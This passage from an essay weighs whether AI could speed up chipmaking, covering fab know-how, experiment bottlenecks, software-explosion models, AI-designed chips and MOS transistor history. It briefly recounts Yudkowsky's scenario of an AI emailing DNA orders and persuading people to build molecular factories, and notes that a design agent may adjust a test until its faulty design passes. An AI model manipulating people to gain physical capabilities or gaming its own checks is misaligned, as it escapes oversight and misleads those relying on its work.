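The result matters for know-how because it doesn't require AI to have mastered chipmaking at the start. It holds despite bottlenecks as long as AI keeps taking over tasks fast enough, but a sceptic about fabs would deny that AI will do so. *Considerations on transformative AI and explosive growth from a semiconductor-industry perspective* describes a future in which highly capable AI arrives but doesn't speed up the other inputs to AI research by much, and so has no transformative effect on short timescales.

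### How much of chip research is thinking

The 60% figure is an assumption that depends on what counts as thinking. Forethought includes all the cognitive research and design work at Nvidia, TSMC and ASML in its chip technology loop and calls that work virtual, but it also says hardware experiments have to take place in the physical world. These claims are consistent only if the thinking can be separated from the experiments that inform it.

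The Samsung engineer's essay, *Why AGI May Not Significantly Accelerate Chip Manufacturing*, separates hardware design from chip production and suggests that we can perhaps rule out production as a source of even 1% of the growth in AI capabilities. The essay treats finding out why wafers fail and raising the yield as part of production, whereas Forethought's definition would count much of the same work at TSMC as research. A process engineer's work could therefore be labour that AI will automate in Forethought's account and part of the bottleneck in the essay.

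The essay also assumes that AI can do the engineer's work, so the two sides disagree mainly about how much that would help.

A broad definition of thinking can make automation look easier than it is. Davidson's report for Open Philanthropy counts as cognitive any part of a job that somebody could do remotely or that the brain does, including a plumber making sense of what is in front of them. So working out which seal on an etching machine has failed is cognitive work, while replacing the seal is not. The definition is reasonable, but an AI would need cameras, sensors and probably a cooperative technician to do the cognitive part. If α includes such work, AI can't do everything α covers from a data centre.

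A better estimate of α might come from chipmakers' research budgets. If the Cobb-Douglas function is roughly right, the share that goes to salaries for mental work should be close to α. The budgets wouldn't be enough to estimate σ, which would require observing what happened when a company had far more analysis than usual but the same number of wafers.

### How an AI could get the know-how

Most of the know-how behind today's chips exists in files or in people's heads. An AI developer could partner with a chipmaker, hire its engineers, buy a company or record experts at work. It could also run its own experiments.

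Partnering with a chipmaker looks like the quickest way for an AI to acquire the know-how. TSMC has the same direct access to its own work that AI labs have to theirs, so it could give an AI its recipes, machine logs and failed wafers, and let it question the engineers. But the chipmaker would have a strong bargaining position. Forethought expects the owners of the semiconductor supply chain to have significant indirect power over this kind of progress, and many of them are in Taiwan, South Korea, Japan and the Netherlands. Legal negotiations and government decisions could therefore delay even an AI that is able to learn the trade.

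Hiring engineers doesn't require a chipmaker's consent, but each engineer knows only part of the process. Buying a company brings its staff, records and machines together, which matters because so much know-how concerns particular machines. But even TSMC doesn't know everything about how its suppliers make their equipment. A buyer who wanted all the know-how would have to keep buying companies down the supply chain, including the one that polishes mirrors for EUV machines.

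Recordings could capture some of what engineers do without noticing, but they contain the results of experiments that somebody else chose. In *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics*, Yudkowsky (2013) mentions that some basic results in computer science suggest that a learner who can ask its own questions learns at a very different rate from one who can only study answers to questions already asked. An AI with recordings of a thousand engineers might know their habits very well without knowing which were necessary. To find out, it would have to change part of the process and run wafers through it.

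*Automating R&D is not sufficient for superintelligence* argues, more pessimistically, that getting good at most things requires practice and that AI companies lack the data their models would need to practise on. It claims that learning more from each example wouldn't help, because in most cases the data doesn't exist, and that simulation wouldn't either, partly because automated AI researchers couldn't judge success at tasks they didn't yet understand.

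The point about judging success seems weaker for chips than for many other jobs, because a fab can measure whether a transistor switches and how many chips on a wafer work. Deciding which problem to tackle first may need more judgement. The point about practice is much stronger, because practising means using a fab. A developer with money and a willing partner could probably get most of the existing know-how, but it would also need time on the machines to learn what nobody knows yet.

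### Whether greater intelligence needs fewer experiments

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), has long argued that an AI much more intelligent than humans could learn far more from the same evidence. In his 2008 story *That Alien Message*, humanity receives a picture from another universe every ten years. By thinking about each one until the next arrives, people work out much of that universe's physics from a handful of pictures. Yudkowsky concludes that even Einstein used evidence very inefficiently, and that a superintelligence watching an apple fall through a webcam would consider general relativity as a hypothesis by the third frame.

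The argument's basic mathematics is sound. On average, one bit of data can rule out at most half of the remaining probability, so picking the right answer from *N* equally likely ones takes at least log₂*N* bits. For a trillion possible recipes, that is about 40 bits. A single microscope image can contain far more than that, so information theory doesn't require the hundred or so tries an engineer usually makes.

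But the bound assumes perfect reasoning, data that distinguishes between the possibilities, and a list of possibilities that includes the right answer. Engineers at a fab trying to explain a new kind of defect may not have thought of the cause, and more measurements of the wrong quantity won't reveal it.

The writer titotal, a computational physicist, makes a similar reply about the apple. Two apples half a metre apart attract each other with a force of a few trillionths of a newton, while a gentle breeze pushes on each of them billions of times harder. No webcam could detect the attraction. To measure gravity between objects in the laboratory, Henry Cavendish needed a 160 kg ball, a delicate balance and an enclosure to keep out the wind. titotal also asks readers to look for clues about relativity in a picture of an apple and a picture of grass, then reveals that both were made with computer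 graphics software that does not model relativity.

This refutes the apple example, at least as a claim that the AI could have any confidence in its answer. It doesn't refute the broader argument, and titotal agrees that a real AI would have far more to work with. An AI partnered with a chipmaker would start with the physics literature and years of measurements from working fabs. In MIRI's *A reply to Francois Chollet on intelligence explosion* (2017), Yudkowsky makes the more careful claim that needing some experience doesn't mean needing a lot. He guesses that AI researchers who thought a thousand times faster, with access to computers but no new physical experiments, might make progress 50 times faster. On that guess, waiting would cancel most of the gain from faster thinking, even in software, where experiments are quick.

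The fullest list of ways to save experiments is in *Won't AIs be limited by their ability to design and run experiments?*, on the website for *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a book by Yudkowsky and Nate Soares. An AI could:

- notice that existing data already contains the answer
- find a faster test that is just as reliable
- run many quick, unreliable tests in parallel
- combine several tests and untangle the results afterwards
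- build equipment that does the experiments faster
- design something that works whichever theory is true, and skip the test

Several of these would help in a fab. For example, an AI could vary many settings in one batch of wafers and use results too complicated for a human engineer to interpret. But running ten thousand wafers at once doesn't bring the result of step 350 any sooner than running one. If a second experiment depends on the result of the first, the AI has to finish the first before starting the second. Yudkowsky himself emphasizes this kind of dependence. He observes that Intel didn't hire twice as many researchers to produce new generations of chips twice as fast, and infers that its most valuable discoveries had to build on earlier ones.

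The website's historical example is the Human Genome Project, which planners expected to take 15 years and cost $3 billion. It finished two years early and $300 million under budget, and researchers mapped most of the genome in the last two years, using better methods and equipment. This is good evidence that people can ease a bottleneck by concentrating on it. It also fits the idea of a delay fairly well, since most of the project's 13 years passed before this rapid mapping began.

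Both sides use Einstein as an example. *If Anyone Builds It* argues that the eight-year wait for an eclipse to confirm general relativity delayed nothing, because the theory already explained an oddity in Mercury's orbit. titotal argues that astronomers knew about that oddity only because they had made precise observations over centuries. Both are right, and whether an AI could make progress on chips without waiting for new experiments depends on whether somebody has already made the measurements it needs. Existing fab data probably contains many answers that engineers have missed, but it can't contain the signature of a fault that no sensor records, or the behaviour of a material that nobody has yet put on a wafer.

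In the 2013 paper, Yudkowsky offers a test of whether thinking or equipment limits a field. Most laboratories shut at night so that the researchers can sleep, which suggests that faster researchers would speed up the work. Astronomers and particle physicists schedule every minute of their telescopes and accelerators, so they might not get more done if they thought twice as fast. Leading fabs run day and night, so by this test they seem to be limited more by equipment, although some of the research that supports them may not be.

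Yudkowsky expects a rational AI to invest in whatever is scarce, such as faster sensors and tools. He concedes that building these takes longer than rewriting an algorithm, which could rule out a very sudden takeoff. He also doubts that an AI would wait for new chips from "Intel-style factories" while it had other ways to improve.

### Estimating one technology at a time

Much of this disagreement persists because people argue about technology in general. Epoch AI's *The missing half of AI futurism debates* (July 2026) argues that forecasters have thought a lot about how capable AI might become and very little about how hard particular technologies are to develop. It recommends that researchers define one technology concretely, state their assumptions about the AI (how many copies there are, how fast they think, and what machines they control), and then estimate how long the AI would take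 to develop the technology or what resources it would need.

Epoch AI knows of only one public example, by Damon Binder, who designed a minimal solar power system for an economy with abundant robot labour and found that it could double in size within weeks. Epoch AI's historical examples are encouraging but, as it admits, hand-picked. In 1903 Konstantin Tsiolkovsky calculated that liquid-fuelled rockets could reach the speeds needed for space travel, 41 years before a rocket reached space. Arthur C. Clarke proposed communications satellites in fixed positions above the equator about 19 years before one was in orbit. Both men showed that something was possible, which is easier than predicting how long it would take.

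Epoch AI replies to the objection that nobody can model a superintelligence by arguing that considering a weaker AI can still give a useful bound. If a billion AIs at the level of top human experts could develop a technology within a few years, smarter ones could too. If they couldn't, people could then debate which extra abilities would make the difference.

Epoch AI's method would suit chips better than most of its own examples, which do not include chips. Somebody could take the node after TSMC's A14, assume a million AI process engineers with full access to the company's records, and work out which wafer runs have to be done in sequence. They would then estimate how many of those runs better analysis could remove and how long each of the rest would take. This would replace a guess about σ with a list of specific experiments that chip engineers could dispute one by one. Getting the list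 might be the hardest part, since the people best able to write it work for companies that keep this information secret.

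## The view that software, design or new kinds of hardware can bypass the problem

An AI system might make a lot of progress without learning to run a fab. It could write software that gets more out of existing chips, or design better chips for a process that TSMC already runs well. More speculatively, it could find a way to make computers without fabs.

### More from the same chips

Most forecasters expect software to improve first, because it has the shortest lags. Software here includes training methods, data, the tools around a model and anything else that produces better AI from the same chips. Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) collects estimates of past software progress. Between 2012 and 2019, the computation needed to train an image-recognition system to a fixed standard fell 44-fold. For language models, the computation needed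 halved about every eight months between 2012 and 2023, with a plausible range of five to 14 months.

The cost of reaching a given benchmark score has fallen faster still, by about 13-fold a year, Epoch AI estimates in *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology* (September 2026). In January 2025, scoring 75% on a PhD-level science test cost about 30 cents a question. Less than 18 months later, it cost 0.04 cents, a 750-fold drop compared with the roughly 47-fold drop expected from the average trend.

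Better chips explain only part of this. The peak performance of Nvidia's chips roughly doubled each year in the decade to 2023, so even if chip prices had stayed flat, hardware would account for a factor of about two. That leaves a factor of six or seven for software and lower profit margins. The trend covers only results that AI has already achieved, and reaching a score for the first time may still take many chips.

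Those gains also came from a growing number of human researchers who had more chips every year. If AI took over the research and the number of chips stayed fixed, progress might speed up or run into diminishing returns. Forethought's *Three Types of Intelligence Explosion* puts the chance that the software loop would accelerate by itself at about 50% and the room for improvement at about 12 orders of magnitude (OOMs, or factors of ten). Davidson and Houlden (2025), in *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?*, put the chance at about 60% and the room at 6 to 16 OOMs. Each OOM corresponds to roughly a year of recent AI progress.

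Their model starts when AI replaces every researcher at an AI company with 30 equally able copies, each thinking 30 times as fast. This gives the company 900 times as much thinking, but the median estimate is that software progress becomes only eight times as fast, because the number of chips for experiments stays the same.

After that, the level of software *S* grows at a rate proportional to *R*^λ × *S*^(1−β), where research input *R* is *L*^α × *C*^(1−α). *L* is the amount of thinking, and *C* is the quantity of chips for experiments. A λ below 1 means that researchers working in parallel get in one another's way, and a positive β means that improvements become harder to find. AI does the research, so *L* rises in proportion to *S*. Each doubling of software therefore takes 2^(β − λα) times as long as the one before, and progress accelerates if λα is greater than β. The ratio λα/β is *r*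 for thinking alone. Davidson and Houlden's estimates of it range from 0.4 to 3.6, with a median of 1.2.

The eightfold speed-up implies that λα is roughly 0.3, because 900 to the power of 0.3 is close to 8. With that value and the middle estimate of 1.2 for *r*, each doubling takes only about 3% less time than the last, so the loop barely accelerates and most of the gain comes from the initial jump. Each doubling would take 14% less time than the last if *r* were 3.6, and 37% more if *r* were 0.4.

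That jump is still large. Davidson and Houlden assume that software accounts for half of recent AI progress, so if software improved eight times as fast for a year, AI would make four years of ordinary progress in that year. Their simulations give about a 60% chance of fitting more than three years of progress into one, and about a 20% chance of more than ten. They describe the model as a back-of-the-envelope calculation, and its estimate of how far software can improve before reaching its limits is mostly guesswork.

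### Experiments that need chips

Software research also needs chips, because researchers have to test their ideas by training models. Davidson and Houlden set σ, the elasticity of substitution between thinking and experiments, to 1, which they call an important assumption. With a σ of 0.5, the 2.5-fold limit on research effort in the earlier table would rule out the eightfold speed-up.

Forethought replies that better algorithms also reduce the computation a given experiment needs. If that computation halves every eight months, the same chips can run eight times as many experiments after two years. Fabs have no equivalent, since a better manufacturing process doesn't move wafers through any faster and often adds steps. But the reply holds only if small experiments predict how large models will behave. An idea that shows its value only in the largest model a company can train will always need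 most of that company's chips, however efficient algorithms become.

The length of training runs is a smaller problem. A company that halves the computation needed for a given level of capability can finish a three-month run in six weeks instead of training a better model. Davidson and Houlden find that their broad conclusion still holds when some of the progress goes into shortening runs.

Research taste, meaning skill at choosing experiments and learning from them, might help most. Better taste makes each experiment more useful, even when a company has more ideas than chips to test them on, a point at which faster coding adds less and less. In simulations that track taste separately from coding, some runs reach superintelligence within months. In others, the self-improvement loop stalls until more chips arrive, which would make fabs the bottleneck again.

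### Better designs for existing processes

A chip designer doesn't need to know a fab's recipes. The fab gives its customers rules, such as how close together two wires may run, and models of how its transistors behave. Nvidia designs its chips within those rules and owns no fab. An AI could do the same, using TSMC's process know-how without acquiring it.

The best evidence that design matters comes from Bill Dally, Nvidia's chief scientist. Dally (2023), in *Hardware for Deep Learning*, separates the factors behind a roughly 1,000-fold rise in the peak AI performance of a single Nvidia chip over about ten years. Dally (2024), in *DL Efficiency Through Technology*, extends the figures to a rise of about 5,000-fold over 12 years. Because the factors multiply, the fair way to divide the credit is by their logarithms, so that every doubling counts the same.

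| Source of the gain | Ten years | Share | Twelve years | Share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simpler number formats | 16 | 40% | 32 | 41% |
| More complex instructions | 12.5 | 37% | 12.5 | 30% |
| Manufacturing process | 2.5 | 13% | 3 | 13% |
| Sparsity (skipping zeros) | 2 | 10% | 2 | 8% |
| Larger chips | – | – | 2 | 8% |

Moving from 28 nm to 5 nm, which took the industry a decade and huge sums of money, accounts for about 13% of the gain. In *Heeding Huang's Law*, Nvidia's own article on the 2023 talk, Merritt contrasts this with the previous generation of computer design, when engineers relied mostly on smaller transistors.

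The design gains came from simple ideas. AI models work almost as well with short, imprecise numbers as with long ones, and short numbers need much smaller circuits. On a 45 nm process, a multiplier for 32-bit floating-point numbers takes up 7,700 square micrometres and one for 8-bit integers takes up 282, so about 27 of the small ones fit in the same space. Another idea was to make each instruction do more work. Fetching an instruction and its data uses about 20 times as much energy as a single multiply-and-add. Newer instructions trigger a whole matrix multiplication, which cuts the overhead to around a fifth of the energy used for the arithmetic.

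However, the 13% probably understates how much the process mattered, because the categories depend on one another. Nvidia's 2012 chip, the K20X, had about 7 billion transistors, and the H100 of 2022 had 80 billion. Newer processes made most of the room for the extra multipliers that Dally credits to formats and instructions. The doubling from larger chips is also partly a manufacturing achievement, because Nvidia joined two chips, each as large as a lithography machine can print, into one processor. Counting that doubling as manufacturing raises the share over 12 years to 21%.

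The breakdown also leaves out memory. Peak performance is useful only if numbers reach the multipliers fast enough, and reading a 32-bit number from a separate memory chip takes over 100 times as much energy as multiplying it. Nvidia's recent chips depend on high-bandwidth memory and advanced packaging, both of which other companies had to learn to manufacture. The 13% figure is therefore closer to a lower bound than a best estimate. Even so, a company with only the 2012 process could plainly have built a much better AI chip than the K20X if it had known what Nvidia knows now.

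Some of these gains can't be repeated. Nvidia has gone from 32-bit to 4-bit numbers in three halvings, and two more would leave a single bit. Dally expects roughly another tenfold gain in efficiency from number formats, sparsity and moving data less. At the past rate of one doubling a year, that would take a little over three years to use up. He expects a further gain of 10- to 100-fold from efficient and specialised models, but that would come from software.

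### What AI has done on real chips

AI tools have already helped design chips that are in use. Google's AlphaChip, which the company described in *Nature* in 2021, decides where to place a chip's large blocks, and Google says it has used the layouts in several generations of its own AI chips. AlphaChip's advantage over other methods is less certain. Researchers at the University of California, San Diego, reported in 2023 that older optimisation methods often did as well or better. Google replied that the researchers had not first trained AlphaChip on earlier chips, as the system requires.

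In 2025 Google introduced AlphaEvolve, a system that uses a language model to propose changes to code and keeps those that score well. It found some unnecessary bits in an arithmetic circuit, and Google removed them from a forthcoming chip. It also made one important piece of training software 23% faster, which shortened the training of Google's Gemini models by 1%. Speeding up one component usually speeds up the whole system by less.

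The most impressive example so far is Jalapeño, OpenAI's first chip, which runs models instead of training them. OpenAI estimates that changes proposed by its models cut the circuit area of the chip's vector unit by about 13% and of its matrix unit by about 10%, according to *AI开始优化芯片“大脑* (2026), an article by the Chinese news site Phoenix (凤凰网). Tests on finished silicon confirmed the improvements. *OpenAI Jalapeño* (Shan, Xie and Nanos, 2026), an analysis for the research firm SemiAnalysis, reports that OpenAI had given a lower figure for the vector unit, 8%, at the Hot Chips conference in August. OpenAI began this work in early 2025 with GPT-4o, a very weak model by today's standards.

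OpenAI has since worked on AMD's chips, and reports that its models improved a combined measure of power, performance and area by up to 14% on important blocks of AMD's leading AI processor. The company says this took under five months, where engineers would usually need about a year, which would make that part of design about 2.4 times as fast. AMD has already included some of the changes in a design it sent for manufacture. These are substantial gains on circuits that experts had already optimised, but the Chinese news site ifeng (凤凰网) rightly warns against reading them as gains for a whole processor. If the matrix units took up 30% of a chip, making them 10% smaller would shrink the chip by 3%.

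OpenAI's *Jalapeño's first results show industry-leading speed and efficiency in AI inference* (2026) reports that Jalapeño as a whole does 1.5 to 1.9 times as much work per watt at peak throughput as comparable Nvidia systems on three public models. OpenAI supplied the numbers, and Shan and colleagues watched the tests in OpenAI's laboratory without running the full set themselves. They think the comparison is somewhat unfair, because Jalapeño uses newer memory than the Nvidia Blackwell systems and will compete with Nvidia's Rubin instead.

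Jalapeño and Rubin use the same TSMC process, so comparing them is a better test of design. On paper, Jalapeño performs 13.4 quadrillion operations a second at 700 watts, or about 19 trillion per watt. Rubin performs between 15 and 19 trillion per watt, depending on its power setting. Jalapeño has a clearer advantage in how much of that capacity it uses, because OpenAI designed it to avoid moving data. In the results available in August, it also produced more text per watt than Rubin, although software for both chips was still immature. Nobody outside OpenAI can say how much of this came from AI and how much from a talented team that knew exactly which models it wanted to run.

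Other results exist only in simulation. *AI agents design an entirely new CPU architecture from scratch, startup claims* (Downing, 2026) describes a processor called Frostbite that delivers 4.59 times the performance per watt of a simple conventional processor, or 3.83 times on 15 workloads that AI had not tuned. The smaller lead is still large, but the baseline is undemanding and nobody has yet measured a physical chip.

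Benchmarks suggest that AI can't yet do the whole job of chip design unaided. Wong (2026), in *IC-Atlas*, gave six AI agents 33 design tasks that ran from a written specification to a physical layout. In 396 runs, 25% of the final digital designs and 35% of the analogue ones passed all the checks. Successful agents often improved their designs greatly. The others struggled with interactions between design stages, threw away designs that worked, or failed to repair a fault after diagnosing it. On another new benchmark, the best agent scored 16.6%, according to The Information's *Nvidia and ChipAgents Launch Evaluation For AI-Powered Chip Design*. Scores this low on a new benchmark rarely last long, so they are weak evidence about the limits of AI design beyond 2026.

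### Why a fast design can still arrive late

OpenAI took nine months to go from initial design to tape-out, when a company sends its finished design to the fab. OpenAI (2026) believes this is the fastest development of an advanced, high-performance custom chip to date. The nine months began with the first code describing the circuits, according to ServeTheHome's *OpenAI Jalapeno Custom AI ASIC at Hot Chips 2026* (2026), but Shan and colleagues count about 16 months from the hiring of the first team members.

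OpenAI's chip reached tape-out in November 2025. The company plans to begin deploying it by the end of 2026, and Shan and colleagues expect most of the production scheduled so far to come near the end of 2027. The schedule therefore runs about 16 months before tape-out and two years after it. If AI had done all the design work instantly, the total would have fallen from about 40 months to 24, so the chips would have arrived about 1.7 times as fast.

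A company can partly avoid this by designing several generations at once, and OpenAI is already well into its second. But the designers of the second chip can't learn from tests of the first until it has been made. Shan and colleagues report that only three of the nine months after tape-out involved testing real silicon. A revised version with about 25% better performance per watt was in the fab by August, and it had to go through the same manufacturing steps as the first.

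Checking a chip design takes time even before it reaches the fab. *Between Spark and Silicon* (Wang, 2026) separates the time needed to produce a design, to show that it is acceptable, and to manufacture and test it. AI can greatly shorten the first while leaving the other two almost unchanged. Changing one line of a design's code may force a tool to rearrange a large part of the chip, and engineers then have to repeat many of their checks. An AI agent may also produce designs faster than anybody can test them, or adjust a test until its own faulty design passes.

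For this reason, Wang cautions against treating vendors' figures as reductions in delivery time. Synopsys, which makes chip-design software, reports that one selected task, producing validated circuit code, became up to 50 times faster. In a 2024 industry survey that Wang cites, only 14% of custom-chip projects worked on the first attempt and 75% ran late. A vendor sponsored the survey and respondents reported on their own projects, but even a generous correction would leave a lot of delay that faster coding wouldn't reduce. Better checking could remove some of that delay, and an AI that raised first-attempt success from 14% to 80% would probably save more time than one that wrote circuit code in seconds.

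Design also depends on unwritten knowledge. *Academia x Industry* (Lee, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), a paper by researchers at Meta and two American universities, describes the "tribal knowledge" that chip companies' engineers keep in their heads, such as why a team can safely ignore a particular timing warning or how to work around power problems on a particular process. Written material is scarce too, because companies protect their designs and error reports with confidentiality agreements, whereas a model can learn programming from billions of lines of public code.

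OpenAI did the core design of Jalapeño itself and partnered with Broadcom, an experienced chip designer that "brought specific knowledge", according to Axios' *OpenAI fires up "Jalapeño," its first homegrown AI chip* (2026). OpenAI says its own models and Broadcom's expertise in turning designs into silicon both contributed to the nine-month schedule. The design route therefore needs little new process know-how, but it still needs experienced designers, or a good substitute for them, and production capacity at TSMC.

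### Skipping the fab

Most alternatives to today's chips, such as chips that compute with light, would still be made in fabs, but molecular manufacturing would not. The engineer K. Eric Drexler proposed it in *Engines of Creation* (1986) and developed it in technical detail in *Nanosystems* (1992). Machines the size of large molecules would position reactive molecules so that each one bonded where the design required. They would build solid objects this way, including computers, without masks, resist or etching.

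Such machines would have to build copies of themselves. A layer of silicon 1 cm square and 100 nm thick contains about 5 × 10¹⁷ atoms, and one machine placing a million atoms a second would take about 16,000 years to assemble it. Six million machines could do it in a day. Self-copying machines, starting from one, would reach that number in only 23 doublings.

*Artificial Intelligence as a Positive and Negative Factor in Global Risk* (Yudkowsky, 2008) describes how an AI might start building molecular factories. The AI would work out how proteins fold, email DNA sequences to laboratories that make molecules to order, and persuade somebody to mix the products. The resulting proteins would form a crude molecular factory, which would build a better one, and so on. This route avoids fabs and also allows faster learning, because a chemist can often test a new protein within days or weeks, while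 a wafer can spend months in the fab.

AI has since largely solved the first step, at least for natural proteins. DeepMind's AlphaFold has predicted their structures accurately since 2020, but no one has built a molecular factory. This doesn't refute Yudkowsky, who had a far more capable AI in mind, but it suggests that folding was not the hardest part.

The Nobel-winning chemist Richard Smalley argued in *Scientific American* in 2001 that Drexler's machines could not work. To control a chemical reaction, a machine would have to control every atom nearby, and there is no room for that many manipulators, a problem he called fat fingers. The manipulators would also bond to the atoms they were meant to move, which he called sticky fingers.

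In an exchange that *Chemical & Engineering News* published in 2003, Drexler replied that his machines had no such fingers and would position whole reactive molecules. He added that living cells already build proteins with molecular machines called ribosomes. Smalley answered that ribosomes and enzymes work in water, where they can't make silicon crystals or most other materials of modern technology. He asked what chemistry Drexler's machines would use if they worked without water.

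Drexler seems to have the better argument about fingers. Researchers have also moved single atoms on purpose, most famously at IBM in 1989, when Don Eigler spelled the company's name with 35 xenon atoms on a surface cooled close to absolute zero. Smalley's question about water is much harder to answer. Drexler offers detailed calculations for stiff, dry machines, but nobody has shown how to build them with the soft, wet machines that already work in living things. The physicist Richard Jones adds, in *Soft Machines* (2004), that objects this small shake constantly and stick to one another. Cells use both effects, while a rigid machine would have to resist them.

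An AI working on a technology as new as molecular computers would not start behind established manufacturers. No company has secret recipes for making them, and no veteran engineer knows by feel when one is about to fail, so TSMC's decades of experience would count for little. But the AI would also have no experts to ask and no records to read. It would have to discover every unexpected reaction and source of contamination for itself, with instruments it had to build because no supplier sells them. Silicon's know-how came from decades of such discoveries, and a new technology could catch up sooner only if its experiments were much quicker or cheaper than a fab's, or if theory could replace far more of them.

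A rival technology would also have to compete with chips that kept improving during its development. If Nvidia's chips kept doubling in performance every year, a technology that took five years to develop would have to compete with chips 32 times as fast as today's.

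## Whether theory or factory experience set the pace of past progress

The three views disagree about what hardware progress mostly needs, and the history of chips offers a rough check. Several important technologies stalled for years before they worked. If they usually lacked theory, a very capable AI could have saved most of those years by thinking. If they lacked clean materials, unwritten practice or a fact that only an experiment could reveal, even that AI would have had to wait through some of the delay. Other delays happened because companies organised the work badly or had no customers for the result, so they are weak evidence about know-how.

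### A transistor that took four decades

More than 99% of today's chips use MOS transistors, according to the Computer History Museum's *Tortoise of Transistors Wins the Race*. MOS stands for metal, oxide and semiconductor, the three layers of the device. A voltage on the metal gate creates an electric field that passes through the insulating oxide into the silicon and controls how much current flows there.

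The physicist Julius Lilienfeld filed patents on a field-effect transistor between 1925 and 1928. According to Laws (2018), in *13 Sextillion & Counting*, Lilienfeld may not have understood why it should work, since the first accepted theory of semiconductors dates from 1931. There is no sign that he ever built one. EEJournal's *A Brief History of the MOS transistor, Part 1* attributes this to the materials, because nobody at the time could make semiconductors nearly pure enough. Oskar Heil had the same idea independently in 1934 and met the same obstacle. So the idea came before the theory, and a better theorist in 1930 would still have needed purer crystals to build the device.

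William Shockley and Walter Brattain tried to build a device of this kind at Bell Labs before the Second World War and failed. After the war, their colleague John Bardeen proposed that electric charges trapped in "surface states" at the semiconductor's surface were keeping the field out. While testing this idea in 1947, Bardeen and Brattain accidentally discovered the bipolar transistor, which works below the surface and so avoids the problem. The bipolar transistor dominated the industry for the next two decades.

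Bardeen was right about the cause, but his explanation did not show how to fix the problem. Two other Bell Labs researchers, Carl Frosch and Lincoln Derick, found the fix by accident in 1955, when they discovered how to grow a layer of silicon dioxide on silicon. Mohamed Atalla's group developed the method further and found that a well-grown oxide greatly reduced the number of trapped charges. By 1960 Atalla and Dawon Kahng had a working MOS transistor. Researchers might have identified silicon dioxide years earlier with a good enough simulation, but no computer in 1947 could have run one.

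Hardly anyone wanted the new transistor, which according to EEJournal was a hundred times slower than the bipolar transistors of the day. Bell Labs did not pursue it. At the electronics company RCA, a manager assigned the subject to a new recruit, Steven Hofstein, reasoning that it would ruin a career and that Hofstein did not yet have one.

### The search for sodium

The transistor was also unstable. Gordon Moore, who ran research at the chip company Fairchild Semiconductor and later co-founded Intel, recalls in *The Role of Fairchild in Silicon Technology* (1998) that making a working one was easy, but its characteristics would not stay the same. They could shift by more than a hundred volts with time, temperature or use, which made the device useless as a product.

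There were many explanations. Bruce Deal, a chemist on the Fairchild team, lists some in his memoir, *A Scientist's Perspective on the Early Days of MOS Technology*, including missing oxygen atoms, protons, polar molecules and ions moving along the surface. According to the Computer History Museum's *1964*, speakers at one symposium compared the rival accounts to blind men describing an elephant.

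In October 1963 another member of the team, Ed Snow, began testing whether some gate metals made transistors more stable than others. Fairchild normally made gates by heating aluminium on a tungsten filament until it evaporated and settled on the oxide. Platinum and tantalum melt at much higher temperatures, so Snow evaporated them with an electron beam instead. (Moore remembers the metal as molybdenum.) These transistors were more stable. Snow then evaporated ordinary aluminium with the electron beam, and those transistors were stable too, which showed that the improvement came from the evaporation method rather than the metal. He next deliberately contaminated transistors with sodium, lithium, magnesium or calcium, and sodium caused the most drift. Researchers later traced the sodium contamination to the tungsten wire, which its makers had drawn through a die with a lubricant that contained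 sodium.

Very little sodium was enough to cause large voltage shifts. Sodium ions carry a positive charge, and when they move through the oxide towards the silicon, they act like an extra voltage on the gate. The shift equals the ions' charge per unit area divided by the oxide's capacitance per unit area. Deal describes oxides 200 nm thick that drifted by 50 volts or more. By this formula, a 50-volt shift requires about 5 × 10¹² ions per square centimetre, which is less than one for every hundred silicon atoms at the surface.

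People who doubt that AI could speed up chipmaking can fairly point out that nobody could have read about this beforehand. Snow wasn't looking for sodium, and he used the electron beam only because platinum is hard to melt. But he was well prepared for what he found, because he had just finished a PhD on how ions migrate through quartz. Researchers had also suspected since the early 1950s that drifting ions could upset germanium transistors. The first member of the team had arrived in March 1963, so the search took about seven months. A well-read AI might well have tested for sodium first and saved some of the three years since the first working device, but it would have found it much harder to guess what lubricant the wire's manufacturer used.

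Once researchers understood the contamination problem, anyone could learn about it from a textbook. This supports the view that missing know-how only delays progress, because people no longer need luck to discover the problem. Sceptics can reply that the next contaminant won't be in any textbook, just as this one wasn't at first.

### Two dozen papers and no product

Between 1964 and 1967 Deal, Snow, their colleague Andrew Grove and their manager published more than two dozen papers on silicon and its oxide, and Grove turned the group's course notes into the standard textbook. Fairchild still couldn't consistently make stable MOS transistors in its development groups or its Mountain View factory.

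One reason is that an engineer who knew sodium was to blame still had to find where it came from. Carlson, Osborne and colleagues (1966) examined heat-resistant furnace materials and found that some contained 1% to 5% sodium or potassium. Wafers also pick up contamination during cleaning and while workers attach contacts. A factory had to control all of these sources every day, and a paper about the physics of oxides was only a starting point.

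Fairchild also had problems unrelated to knowledge. Moore mainly blames Fairchild's success with bipolar chips, which kept the company busy, and adds that MOS chips needed special care at points where bipolar chips did not. Customers weren't asking for MOS chips, according to EEJournal's *A Brief History of the MOS transistor, Part 2*. Frank Wanlass, who had invented the low-power circuits that nearly all processors now use, grew frustrated and left in December 1963. He joined General Microelectronics, a start-up founded to make MOS chips. Its big calculator project failed because the process was too immature for reliable manufacturing, as Laws describes.

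Moore and Robert Noyce left Fairchild in 1968 to found Intel. They chose a version of the technology with a silicon gate, an idea that came out of a brainstorming session at Bell Labs in February 1966, according to the Science History Institute. Bell Labs had described it on paper and Fairchild had built a few devices, but Intel made it work in mass production through a long series of small changes. According to EEJournal's *A Brief History of the MOS transistor, Part 6*, Intel's first MOS memory chip was too slow and too small to sell well, but the next, introduced in October 1970, was a hit. IBM took longer and needed far more people. Moving MOS technology from its research laboratory into its factories involved thousands of staff at five sites, and the first computers to use the chips came out in 1972.

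| Delay | Period | What was mainly missing |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody could build Lilienfeld's device | 1925–1947 | Materials, and to some extent theory |
| Trapped charges kept the field out | 1947–1960 | Materials: a good oxide, found by accident |
| Companies ignored a slow transistor | from 1960 | Demand |
| Transistors drifted | 1960–1963 | Theory of the cause, then clean materials |
| Factories could not repeat laboratory results | 1963–1970 | Unwritten practice and organisation |
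| MOS chips did not sell | 1964–1970 | Demand and organisation |

Nobody had a working device for the first 35 of the 45 years, and for most of that time the materials weren't good enough, so better theory alone would have shortened this history by less than one might expect. The last decade is the best, though imperfect, evidence that unwritten practice mattered. Intel succeeded with the same published science as Fairchild and some of the same people, so focus probably mattered as much as skill.

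### EUV lithography

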